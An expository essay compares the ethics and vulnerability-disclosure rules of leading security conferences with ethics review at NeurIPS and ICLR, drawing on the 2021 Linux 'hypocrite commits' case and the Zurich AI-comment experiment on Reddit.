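# Security conference ethics and disclosure rules as a model for machine learning conferences

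## What security conferences require of authors

Computer security researchers study how systems fail under attack, and much of their work is finding flaws in products that people already use. They publish mainly at conferences. Since 2013, the leading security conferences have gradually added rules on how authors may treat people and systems during a study and when they must warn the vendor, the company or project responsible for a flawed product. Some researchers now propose that machine learning conferences adopt the same rules, especially for papers that attack deployed AI models.

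The field has four leading conferences: the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). At each, a program committee (PC) of researchers reviews the submissions and decides, under its chairs, which to accept. The committee has no authority over anyone's laboratory, but its decisions matter because academic careers in the field depend heavily on papers at these venues. Researchers can publish a rejected paper elsewhere, but two of the 20 researchers whom Hantke, Mrowczynski, Dralle and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a study of ethics procedures at the four conferences, said that such papers have "basically no impact" and count for little in academic assessments.

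Universities also have institutional review boards (IRBs), which review research on human subjects before it begins. In the US, government-funded research on human subjects must have IRB approval, and universities generally require it for other such research too. Many other countries have no equivalent. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez et al., 2025) explains that IRBs are also poorly suited to security research, because a board may decline to review a study of a software flaw that has no human subjects, or may lack the technical knowledge to judge it.

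The Menlo Report of 2012 is a US statement of ethical principles for research on information and communication technology. It adapts an older report on biomedical research and sets out four principles: respect for persons (which includes informed consent), beneficence (weighing harms against benefits), justice (a fair spread of burdens and benefits), and respect for law and public interest. Conferences were slow to take it up. IEEE S&P was the first of the four conferences to cite it in a call for papers, in 2022. The US Department of Homeland Security has since archived the report without naming a successor.

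The central practice for flaws in products is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the researcher privately reports the flaw to those who can fix it and gives them time before publishing. USENIX, the association behind USENIX Security, explained the reasoning in its guidelines for 2026. Attackers can use a flaw that is published before anyone has fixed it, but telling no one leaves users exposed to attackers who may find it independently. Fixes take time, so authors should send the private report early. When a flaw affects many organisations, authors may do better to work through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

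Security research can therefore do harm both when a study is conducted and when it is published. An experiment can put its participants under excessive stress, or a scan can crash an old network. A published paper can later hurt people by revealing a flaw that nobody has fixed. Reviewers who read about an unfixed flaw can still insist that the authors warn the vendor before the paper appears, but by the time they read about an experiment that mistreated its participants, the experiment is over.

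Work on AI models can raise ethical problems through both its experiments and its publication. The USENIX guidelines already cover experiments on live services that give access to non-public models, and they tell authors to consider the provider's costs and the effects on its other users. Publication raises problems when a paper describes a guardrail bypass, which is a way to make an AI model produce what its provider trained or set it to refuse.

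### A paper under the IEEE S&P rules for 2027

The 2027 rules of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy require authors to complete an "Ethics Considerations" field when they register a paper on the submission website. Authors who see no ethical issue enter "None", though the organisers encourage them to explain how they reached that conclusion, since reviewers otherwise have little basis for judging it. Authors who tested a live system belonging to someone else should also describe how they limited the harm, including wasted staff time and confused or upset users. Authors who present a new attack or tool should discuss how others could misuse it.

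Reviewers can then flag the paper as ethically doubtful. A flagged paper goes to the research ethics committee (REC), a group of PC members who examine such cases and advise the chairs. Former REC chairs told Hantke and colleagues that one or two members usually read the paper, put questions to the authors through the submission website and try to resolve any remaining issues. The REC can recommend rejection, but the PC chairs make the decision.

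Some conferences have accepted a disputed paper with a public statement about its ethics instead of rejecting it. One such paper was Encore, a 2015 study of web censorship that critics said could put internet users under repressive governments at risk. Among the interviewees, one chair valued the statement as a warning to other researchers, but others thought the practice set a bad precedent, especially because preprints of the same paper circulate without the statement. IEEE S&P now publishes a short review with every accepted paper, giving the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. The authors may add a reply.

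The REC sees only the submissions that reviewers flag, and a reviewer absorbed in the technical content can miss an ethical problem. One interviewee suggested that RECs also check a random sample of submissions.

For the smart lock, the most important rule is the one on disclosure to the manufacturer. IEEE S&P strongly recommends that authors disclose a vulnerability before they submit. If they have not, the paper must explain why and set out their plan for doing so. They must disclose no later than the rebuttal deadline, the date by which authors answer the reviewers' questions. Authors who cannot meet this deadline must write to the chairs, who grant more time only in exceptional situations. The conference no longer accepts papers conditionally, so reviewers decide based on the information they have, and they may treat missing disclosure as grounds for rejection.

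The conference's 2025 call instead used a disclosure window of 45 to 90 days between the private report and publication, which sets how much time the vendor should get. The 2027 deadline sets only the date by which the vendor must have been notified. A committee can check this more easily during review, but how much time the vendor has left depends on the publication schedule.

USENIX Security has a stricter rule about when disclosure should begin. Its 2025 and 2026 guidelines tell authors to disclose a vulnerability as soon as they discover it. Authors who want to delay must argue convincingly that waiting is best for users or for people in general. The committee may reject a submission that offers neither disclosure nor a good argument for delaying it. The 2026 guidelines add that authors should state whom they told and what happened as a result.

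In the first review cycle for USENIX Security 2026, a vendor told of a vulnerability at the submission deadline would have had about 20 weeks before final papers were due, after which USENIX publishes them online. A vendor told at the end of the rebuttal period would have had nine weeks. Either vendor could have had less time, because both conferences let authors post a preprint while the paper is under review.

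Researchers who deal with vendors want some flexibility in these rules. Interviewees described to Hantke and colleagues vendors that had broken agreed embargoes and hardware makers whose product cycles are too long for a standard disclosure schedule. Finding the right recipient for a report can also be hard. A participant in the interviews by Sri Ramulu and colleagues said that researchers sometimes do not know which software library contains the flaw, let alone who maintains it.

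### How the USENIX Security rules grew and then loosened

Security researchers discussed ethics before their conferences had rules about it. In the 2000s, they argued over whether it was acceptable to infiltrate botnets (networks of hijacked computers) or use leaked personal data. Program committees were then small enough to meet in one room and discuss every submission. USENIX Security put the first sentence on research ethics into its call for papers in 2013. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and CCS in 2017.

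IEEE S&P and USENIX Security introduced research ethics committees (RECs) in 2022. Interviewees linked them partly to the uproar over the 2021 "hypocrite commits" paper, whose authors had sent deliberately flawed code to the Linux project, although one senior researcher called that paper a catalyst for a change already under way. Growth also contributed, because submissions have more than doubled since 2020 and the reviewing committees are now too large to settle ethical questions in a group discussion. CCS has kept a looser system in which the chairs of each subject track handle ethical concerns.

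USENIX Security went furthest in 2025, when it required an ethics section in every submission and gave authors an extra page for it and for a statement on sharing data and code. Authors had to consider ethics but did not have to follow the new guidelines exactly. According to Hantke and colleagues, the conference desk-rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, turning them away without full review, mainly because they lacked the ethics section. The chairs counted 245 administrative rejections of all kinds in the first cycle and 105 in the second, out of 2,385 submissions over the year. The drop suggests that authors learned the rules quickly, though it does not show whether they thought harder about ethics.

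For 2026, USENIX also prescribed the content. By default, authors had to write a stakeholder analysis in a separate appendix of up to one page. They had to identify everyone the research might affect, including companies, users and the research team, and describe the effects of the study and its publication on each. They then had to name the ethical principles they had considered, list the harms they had and had not reduced, and separately justify the decision to do the research and the decision to publish it. Harms included violations of rights, such as studying data that users expect to remain private, even if nobody suffered a tangible loss. Authors could use another method if they justified it. The chairs could desk-reject a paper if its appendix was inadequate or had the wrong title.

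Many security researchers had not done this kind of writing before. One laboratory turned its working notes into *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). The guide uses worked examples from the laboratory's papers to help other teams with the first step, identifying stakeholders. CCS adopted the USENIX guidelines as its reference on community standards for 2026.

USENIX Security's preliminary call for 2027 makes the previously mandatory ethics appendix optional, though "strongly encouraged". The call lists this first among its changes and gives no reason for it. Reviewers still evaluate the ethics of every submission, and the committee may still reject a paper on ethical grounds. The organisers expect most papers to use established methods and need little ethical analysis, and they want to reserve serious effort for new or substantial risks. The call has no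 disclosure rule of its own and refers authors to the 2026 guidelines for examples and advice.

The argument for a mandatory ethics section is that an optional one misses the authors who need it most. One chair told Hantke and colleagues that the most troublesome papers come from people who do not realise that ethics applies to their work, and such authors are unlikely to add an optional appendix. However, two interviewees pointed out that few submissions have ever raised serious concerns, so a universal requirement burdens every author because of a few. Hantke and colleagues favour a mandatory section with clearly defined exceptions, under which authors would answer a few standard questions and certify that their paper needs no longer discussion. IEEE S&P's compulsory field, where "None" is a permitted answer, is already close to that.

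### Effects on papers and authors

The broadest evidence on what authors write comes from Sri Ramulu and colleagues, who examined all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024, before any of the conferences required an ethics section. They coded each paper by hand for discussion of ethics, review-board approval, disclosure and the Menlo principles. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 papers, but most of those offered theory, system designs or detection methods and reported neither specific vulnerabilities nor research on people. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics. Disclosure of vulnerabilities came up in 257 papers, and only 36 mentioned the Menlo Report by name.

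Hantke and colleagues covered a longer period with a cruder method, searching the four conferences' papers from 2000 to 2024 for terms such as "ethical considerations" and "review board". These terms were largely absent until the late 2000s. By 2024 they appeared in 22.3% of papers, ranging from 16.5% at CCS to 28.3% at USENIX Security. The hand count for the same year is somewhat higher, at 27%. Hantke and colleagues rightly treat their figure only as background, because the rise may partly reflect a growing share of studies on human behaviour, where authors have long discussed ethics.

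These counts measure only what authors report. A paper may have a thorough ethics section even if the study was careless, and projects dropped on ethical grounds don't produce papers. Several of the 24 researchers Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed said they had abandoned ideas for that reason. Neither study measured whether conference rules have reduced harm.

The best available evidence of how these requirements affect authors is what authors themselves say. Hantke and colleagues analysed 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers between April 2025 and January 2026. The interview sample is small and probably leans towards people who care about ethics, so it shows the range of opinions better than how common each one is.

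More than half of the 20 interviewees said that ethics sections help them reflect on their research. One said of USENIX Security 2025, "I thought more about ethics than I did for any other conference." Junior researchers use other people's sections as models for their own studies. The sections also help reviewers, because a written account can clear up a misunderstanding before it becomes an accusation. Interviewees also valued RECs as a second opinion, and two praised USENIX Security's decision in 2025 to pair philosophers with technical members on its committee.

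The complaints are about what happens when authors are required to write such sections. Two junior researchers admitted that they copy wording from other papers or have a language model write the text. One PC chair said "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the mandatory section, mainly because of the desk rejections. A senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse one password everywhere. Several interviewees wanted a structured checklist like the one at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, partly so that authors would know what to write and would not have a paper rejected over a formality.

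Half of the interviewees complained that the rules change from year to year, even at the same conference. Requirements also differ between venues, so authors who resubmit a rejected paper may have to rewrite its ethics section. One participant had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. The interviewees liked the idea of a single ethics committee for all four conferences, rating it 4.0 out of 5 on average when told to ignore feasibility. However, they doubted that anyone could staff it or that the separate organisations would agree on who pays for it and who is responsible for it.

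The most fundamental complaint is that a committee that reads a finished paper can affect its publication but can no longer protect anyone from the experiment. Three junior researchers wanted to consult an REC while they were still planning a study, but at least four senior researchers thought this unworkable with the people available. Two of the senior interviewees said that authors once had a service for such questions, but it closed for lack of interest. One explanation was that the authors who most need an ethics committee's advice may never think to ask for it.

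## The "hypocrite commits" paper of 2021

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota finished the study behind the "hypocrite commits" paper before any conference reviewer read about it. They tested whether someone could introduce a security flaw into open-source software by disguising it as a small repair. Their target was the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices. Developers email proposed changes to the kernel, called patches, to public mailing lists, where the maintainers of each part of the code review them. A patch that a maintainer accepts becomes a "commit" in the kernel's repository.

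Wu and Lu's *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* defines a hypocrite commit as a patch that fixes a minor bug and quietly creates a worse one. The method relied on "immature vulnerabilities", where the code lacks only one condition for a security flaw. A patch of a few lines can supply that condition while repairing something else. Wu and Lu first studied 138 earlier patches that had introduced bugs, to learn why reviewers miss them. They then used an analysis tool to find three immature vulnerabilities in Linux, wrote small patches that would complete them, and sent the patches to the maintainers without mentioning the study.

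Wu and Lu (2020) described the precautions they had planned in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*. They wrote that whenever a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they immediately pointed out the bug, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and supplied a correct one. They also wrote that maintainers had agreed in all three cases and that no flawed patch had become a commit.

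### The five patches

The fullest record of what happened is the Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), written by ten kernel developers. They traced five patches sent between 4 and 21 August 2020 under two false names, one of them "James Bond". The false names broke the kernel's rules, which require contributors to sign a legal statement about the code they submit.

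| Patch | Sent (2020) | Purpose | Outcome, according to the Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 August | Meant to be flawed | A maintainer accepted it. The change was valid, because the authors had misunderstood how the kernel handles such drivers. |
| 2 | 9 August | Flawed | Maintainers quickly saw that it was invalid and rejected it. |
| 3 | 20 August | Flawed | A reviewer saw that it was wrong and suggested corrections, which the sender ignored. |
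| 4 | 21 August | Flawed | The maintainer found it incorrect and suggested alternatives. The sender apologised. |
| 5 | 4 August | Genuine fix, sent under a false name by mistake | Maintainers ignored it, because by then they knew the name was false. |

This is hard to reconcile with the precautions the authors described. According to the Board, no maintainer approved a flawed patch and then had to be stopped from merging it. The one patch that was accepted was harmless only because the authors had failed to make it harmful. Kernel developers later asked for it to be removed because it had been submitted under a false name.

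The IEEE S&P'21 Program Committee (2021) gave the conference's own account in a statement. The committee and the Board agree that patch 1 was valid, that patch 5 was not part of the study and that none of the three flawed patches entered the kernel. They disagree about why the flawed patches were kept out. The Board concluded that patch review had "worked as intended", while the committee wrote that developers had turned the patches down for various reasons, not necessarily related to the bugs themselves.

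The difference matters because the paper's thesis was that reviewers miss such bugs. If the maintainers spotted the hidden flaws, the experiment is evidence against that thesis, but if they rejected the patches for other reasons, it provides little evidence either way. The Board's details give some support to the PC's caution. Patch 2, for instance, copied a bad patch that someone had submitted before, so maintainers had a reason to recognise it. Three flawed patches would be too few to settle the question anyway.

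### Acceptance and the first objections

Four reviewers read the paper for IEEE S&P in the autumn of 2020. Two gave it an Accept and two a Weak Accept, which put it in the top 5% of submissions. They noted that the basic threat was not new, but thought the paper explained well why it is easier to carry out than people expect. One reviewer briefly raised a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. The committee was working online instead of meeting because of the pandemic and the conference's several deadlines, and it did not discuss the paper, which all four reviewers wanted to accept.

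The objections began in November, when the authors posted the abstract on Twitter. Several people complained that the study had experimented on human beings, and on 1 December Sarah Jamie Lewis and others sent the conference a letter. The PC chairs talked to the reviewers and asked the authors to consult their university's IRB. Wu and Lu explained that they had not consulted it before the study because they were examining a process, not individuals, and had collected no personal information. The IRB ruled that the study was not human-subjects research and was therefore outside its jurisdiction. The reviewers and chairs discussed the paper again and kept it in the program.

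The PC later called this request a mistake, since authors should get an IRB's ruling before they run a study. When members read the IRB documents in 2021, they found that the authors had told the board too little about the experiment, so the case can't show how a fully informed board would have ruled. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite the case as a sign that an IRB determination may not be a sufficient basis for ethical decisions in security research. That seems right even apart from the missing details, because the board had decided whether the study fell within its jurisdiction, and the conference treated that decision as clearance.

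### The ban and the withdrawal

On 6 April 2021 Aditya Pakki, a member of the same research group, sent the kernel developers another set of poor patches. Two developers objected to one of them within days. On 20 April Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer, accused the group of experimenting on the community again and told colleagues to reject submissions from the university by default. Edge (2021) reported in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* that Kroah-Hartman had prepared to reverse 190 earlier commits and set aside 68 more for manual review. On 21 April the university's computer science department suspended the research.

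Kroah-Hartman's suspicion was understandable but apparently mistaken. Pakki said that the new patches came from an analysis tool, and the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) described them as poor work sent in good faith. The Board's volunteers nonetheless had to check everything the group had contributed. Of the 435 commits they re-reviewed, they found 349 correct and 39 in need of fixing. Other developers had already fixed another 25. Of the remaining 22, one was a commit that its author wanted removed, and the others were obsolete or older than the research group. A commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers in the report's list of reviewers.

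Most of the work the study caused thus came from lost trust, long after the maintainers had dealt with the flawed patches. Honest contributors suffered from it too. One developer asked on the mailing list whether the kernel community owed the university an apology, because as late as 29 April Kroah-Hartman had described the university's commits as made in bad faith. Cook (2021), a member of the Board, conceded that the wording should have separated deliberate flaws from honest mistakes. On 9 May Cook thanked the university for its apology and for the bugs it had fixed over the years, and said that both sides would work on mentoring researchers who send patches.

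Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper in a letter of 26 April, writing that they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have others take it as a model. They now thought that researchers should first get a community's leaders to approve their goals and methods. The program committee chairs had been planning a vote on retracting the paper, but the withdrawal came first, so the committee never had to decide whether ethical failings were enough to remove a paper it had accepted.

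### The program committee's reasoning

The program committee published its statement on 6 May, after an investigation that involved the whole committee and more than 170 recorded exchanges between members. It assessed the study against the Menlo Report and found problems under two of the report's headings.

One issue was autonomy. Committee members could not agree on whether the maintainers were formally human subjects. But the Menlo Report also recognises "secondary stakeholders", people who are affected by a study but are not its direct subjects, and the committee had no doubt that the study had violated their autonomy. It could therefore reach a conclusion without settling the human-subjects question, on which the IRB had based its ruling.

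The PC also found that the study failed to balance risks against benefits. The researchers had deceived the maintainers, not debriefed them, and risked putting bugs into critical software. The PC believed that they could have learned as much or more from a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project, with far less potential for harm.

This is the more debatable finding. People who agree to review patches in a simulation know that someone is watching, and they may read more carefully than a maintainer with a full inbox. But a simulation could have tested many reviewers on many patches, whereas the real experiment used three patches. As a compromise, researchers could get permission from a project's leaders without telling the individual reviewers. Commenters at LWN compared this to the fake phishing emails that companies send their own staff. One thought it was overblown to describe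 a few bad patches as experiments on humans. Another replied that employers authorise phishing tests and staff have usually accepted terms of use that allow them, while nobody with authority over the kernel had agreed to anything. One of the four researchers who first complained to the chairs argued in the same thread that wasted time is a harm, and that universities have to meet a higher standard than private businesses.

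The Linux kernel community has since adopted *Researcher Guidelines* that allow research on public code and mailing lists but require explicit individual consent for active research on developers. Under the guidelines, developers have consented to receive patches sent in good faith but not intentionally flawed ones. The individual consent requirement is stricter than the approval from community leaders that Wu and Lu came to recommend.

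The PC also checked the paper's technical claims against the patch details the authors disclosed in April 2021. It found the paper's description of the patches ambiguous and in places misleading, and concluded that the experiments did not convincingly support the main claims. This conclusion weakens the defence that the findings were valuable enough to justify the method. The original reviewers had missed these problems too, since reviewers at such conferences don't normally analyse source code.

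### Reforms on the model of ICLR

The statement ended by listing changes for IEEE S&P 2022. The conference would set up a standing ethics committee that included people with a background in human-subjects research. Authors would tick a box if their work involved human subjects, reviewers would have a box for ethical concerns, and every marked paper would go to the committee whatever its technical merit. IRB approval would not exempt a paper from this review. The conference would also expand the ethics section of its call for papers.

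This followed the example of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference that had recently introduced ethics review. The chairs also planned to discuss a code of ethics similar to ICLR's. A leading security conference therefore borrowed ethics review from machine learning before anyone proposed that machine learning conferences borrow it from security.

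The new committee was announced as having the power to reject papers itself, but that power seems to have shrunk since, as today's RECs only advise the chairs. The case is still prominent in the field. Nine of the 20 researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed named it when explaining why the community had become more sensitive to ethics.

### Whether current rules would have caught the paper

The reviewer's flag is the safeguard most likely to have worked, because one reviewer had already noticed a problem and a formal flag would have sent the paper to an REC before acceptance. But it would have depended on that one reviewer, since the other three were ready to accept the paper without raising the issue.

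The ethics field that authors now fill in might not have revealed the problem. Wu and Lu believed that they were not studying people, and authors who believe that may enter "None". IEEE S&P's 2027 rules are better than a general question because they cover tests on live systems that belong to others and mention wasted staff time. When critics asked Wu and Lu in 2020 whether they had wasted maintainers' time, they said yes and apologised. USENIX Security's stakeholder analysis, now optional, would probably have brought out the same facts, since it is hard to list the people affected by this study without including the maintainers.

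The IRB did not catch the problems with the paper. It ruled on an incomplete description of the research, and the conference relied on that ruling. Two senior researchers suggested to Hantke and colleagues that authors could submit their IRB documents along with the paper. That would have let the program committee find the gaps in the description in December 2020 instead of the following spring.

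A rule on disclosure to vendors would not have helped, because it protects a product's users, and the people wronged here were the maintainers, during the experiment. The authors could even have claimed to comply, since they wrote that they had reported their findings to the Linux community before submitting the paper. They had found that busy reviewers can miss bugs, a problem no vendor can fix within a 90-day disclosure window.

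The conference's own safeguards could have protected the maintainers only by deterring the researchers, who would have needed to know in advance that their paper would be rejected. Rules from the affected community can reach researchers earlier. *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024) followed the kernel's guidelines, sent developers fixes for 32 issues, and received a waiver from the researchers' ethics committee on the grounds that they would not deceive anyone. One study that complied doesn't show how many bad ones the guidelines have prevented.

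### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Prior ethics review can also fail, as a later case involving AI shows. In April 2024 an ethics committee at the University of Zurich considered a plan to test whether AI-written comments could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules.

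They did not follow this advice, according to Retraction Watch, a news site on research misconduct. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-generated comments from dozens of accounts (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). The Decoder put the total at 1,783 comments. The forum's rules banned AI bots, and its users learned of the experiment only after it ended.

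Unlike the board in Minnesota, the committee had seen the problem in time, but it could not enforce its advice. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's assessments are not legally binding and that the researchers are responsible for their own project. The university also said that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, which made it unclear who was answerable for it. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the team apologised and decided not to publish.

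The ethics committee could not refuse the Zurich paper. A conference could have, but only after the experiment had been run, and IEEE S&P was equally late with the Linux study. The Zurich committee has promised stricter reviews and says it will coordinate with online communities before researchers experiment on them.

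## Ethics statements and ethics review at NeurIPS

The ethics procedures at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) grew out of concern about what other people might do with published machine learning research. The Linux and Reddit experiments raised a different concern, because they wronged people while the research was under way.

Brent Hecht and 11 colleagues had raised that concern for computing as a whole in a 2018 blog post, which Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) reissued as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something*. They complained that computing researchers describe the benefits of their work and leave out the harms, as if medical researchers described a treatment without its side effects. They wanted peer reviewers to require every paper to discuss "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", and to support its claims with citations. A paper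 on generating realistic video, for instance, would have to discuss the possible damage to democratic debate and privacy. As a first test of what is "reasonable", they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that has had significant media coverage.

Hecht and colleagues also considered papers likely to do more harm than good. They proposed that researchers first describe technologies or policies that could offset the harm. If that still left no case for a net benefit, in their view, conferences should publish the paper anyway, but universities and employers should hold a record of harmful projects against a researcher, as they do with plagiarism. The proposal therefore relied on researchers being open about harm in the paper itself, whereas coordinated disclosure relies on a private warning before publication.

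### From impact statement to checklist

NeurIPS introduced a similar requirement in 2020, when every submission had to include a broader-impact statement on the work's possible consequences for society, good and bad. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), an assessment by Prunkl and colleagues, reports that the organisers wanted researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as beneficial applications. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers could write that it was not applicable if their work was very theoretical.

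Reviewers checked whether the statement was adequate. A paper could not be rejected for a poor statement alone, but it could be rejected for other ethical problems. Ofer, in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to*, quoted the new rule, under which the conference could reject a submission for ethical reasons "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) states that papers could not be rejected on ethical grounds alone until 2021. This contradicts the report of the 2020 chairs, who rejected four papers because of ethical considerations.

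NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. In March 2021, NeurIPS (2021) announced a paper checklist that also covered subjects such as reproducibility. Authors still had to consider harms such as disinformation, surveillance and security risks, but could discuss them wherever they fitted best. The discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the organisers raised. In ethics guidelines published that August, NeurIPS (2021) said the checklist consolidated the effort begun in 2020.

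The checklist is still mandatory, and NeurIPS desk-rejects papers without it. In its current handbook, NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors who are open about limitations and possible harm. Otherwise authors would have an incentive to hide problems.

NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023, after publishing a draft the year before. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji (2023) argued in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* that researchers can often reduce harm through practical steps such as better documentation and more careful release of models and datasets. The code covers both how authors conduct a study and its possible consequences. The 2026 version requires authors to pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage and to follow their institution's procedures for research on people (NeurIPS,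 2026). If their institution has no formal procedure, they can use an equivalent informal one, such as a review by colleagues.

### Objections to the impact statements

One objection to impact statements is that nobody can predict how others will use a new method. Hecht and colleagues replied that authors already make predictions when they claim benefits, and that many harms are foreseeable. For example, people knew years in advance that self-driving vehicles could disrupt the job market. This reply works better for applied research than for theory, where NeurIPS let authors opt out. The objection has little force against a disclosure rule for attacks on a named product, because the researchers have already shown that the attack works, and whether they have told the vendor is a matter of fact.

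Others expected authors to write empty statements. Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, complained that the 2020 policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues", according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts*. He suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors publish statements about their own effects on society. Hecht and colleagues had foreseen boilerplate and discouraged it, but thought even a stock statement was better than the usual silence. They are right about readers who would otherwise find no mention of harm, but their argument is weaker if the aim is to make authors think, since some junior security researchers admit to copying their ethics sections from other papers.

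The requirements also take up time. Hecht and colleagues conceded that some early papers would bear an unfair share of the burden while standards developed, and expected some of their own to be among them. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) reported in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the checklist's pointers were not enough for ethics reviewers to judge whether authors had reflected properly, so in practice reviewers had to read whole papers in a short time. A separate section on negative impacts would have made this easier, but NeurIPS had just stopped requiring one.

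Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 of the 2020 statements for *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) and examined how authors' engagement, themes and balance of positive and negative effects varied with subject area, geography and type of institution. Nanayakkara and colleagues had earlier analysed 300 statements qualitatively. They found discussion of privacy, labour and the environment, and recommendations for reducing harm, so at least some authors went beyond general remarks. They also examined how specifically authors wrote and how much uncertainty they expressed. Prunkl and colleagues compared the requirement with practices elsewhere and judged it new in many respects. These studies can't settle the dispute over boilerplate, because readers can't tell from a published statement whether writing it changed anyone's research.

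### How ethics review works

Ethics review at NeurIPS begins when a reviewer or an area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a group of papers, flags a submission for a possible violation of the Code of Ethics. The conference then sends the paper to ethics reviewers, whom it recruits separately from the technical reviewers. NeurIPS (2026) asked each volunteer to review up to five papers, either in two weeks in July or in an emergency period that ran until 13 August.

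The ethics reviewers comment on risks and harms and recommend changes that would reduce them. Authors see the comments without the reviewers' names and can reply. The technical reviewers and the area chair then take the comments into account. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs can do so on ethical grounds alone. In past cases, the organisers gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit the paper. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers. If a paper is accepted, its authors decide whether to publish its ethics reviews.

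IEEE S&P divides the work much as NeurIPS does, but NeurIPS puts more emphasis on educating authors. In the 2020 pilot, only flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics reviewers. From 2021, every flagged paper went to them, because the chairs thought all authors could benefit from the feedback. ICLR had fewer people available, so in 2023 it gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. It also accepted five papers on condition that their authors first dealt with the ethics committee's concerns.

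NeurIPS has published figures on ethics review in several places. Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, quotes the chairs' figures for 2020. Bengio and colleagues reported the 2021 figures, and Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) reported the 2022 figures in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*. Later figures come from the next chairs' report (NeurIPS, 2023) and from fact sheets (NeurIPS, 2024, 2025).

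| Year | Papers flagged | Ethics reviewers | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 sent to ethics reviewers | 22 | 4 rejected, 7 conditionally accepted |
| 2021 | 265 (2.9% of submissions) | 105 | 1 rejected, 8 conditionally accepted and later accepted |
| 2022 | 500, or 474 by the 2023 chairs' count | 128 | 4 dataset papers recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
| 2023 | 502 (3.8%) | 396 | None given |
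| 2024 | 958 (5.5%) | 377 | None given |
| 2025 | None given | 641 | None given |

The 2021 row covers only the main track. NeurIPS has a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, where the organisers flagged another ten papers that year and rejected one partly for ethical reasons. In 2022, reviewers flagged 81 papers in that track, and 31 had confirmed ethical problems, which the ethics chairs classed as minor in two papers, serious in 25 and severe in four. The chairs gave no outcomes for the 419 flagged papers in the main track.

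Rejection on ethical grounds is rare wherever NeurIPS has reported it. The 2020 figures look harsher partly because only technically strong papers received an ethics review. Computational Complexity, written without access to the reviews, said there could be legitimate reasons for the four rejections but warned of "a fine line" between enforcing professional ethics and rejecting papers because their questions are unwelcome.

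The share of papers flagged is a poor guide to how ethical the submissions are. The 2023 chairs took a fall in the rate, from 4.37% to 3.77%, as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but a year later the rate rose to 5.48%. Flagging also depends heavily on who reviews a paper. As part of a wider experiment in 2021, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. That is more than the one or none expected by chance, but a paper flagged by one committee still had only about a one in seven chance of being flagged by the other.

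Ethics reviewers also disagreed. In about a quarter of the cases with two ethics reviews, one reviewer saw an ethical issue and the other did not. In about a third, neither saw one, so the flag was probably a mistake. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers simply because the authors presented their results badly.

The 2021 program chairs searched the submissions for keywords to find ethical concerns that reviewers had missed. The search found papers on surveillance, papers on generating faces and voices, and papers using datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The organisers searched again in 2022. A keyword search is an easy way for any conference to rely less on reviewers' flags, although it finds only the problems that someone has thought to look for.

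Bengio and colleagues also reported that some authors had attacked publicly deployed systems without adequately notifying the organisation involved before publication, a problem familiar from security conferences. The chairs named this among the most common issues in 2021 but did not count the cases. Reviewers flagged 51 papers under "privacy and security", but that category also included problems with consent.

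### The NeurIPS rule on telling vendors

In the Code of Ethics in the April 2026 version of its handbook, NeurIPS tells authors who expose a security vulnerability that they "should follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". As of that date, NeurIPS set no deadline for disclosure.

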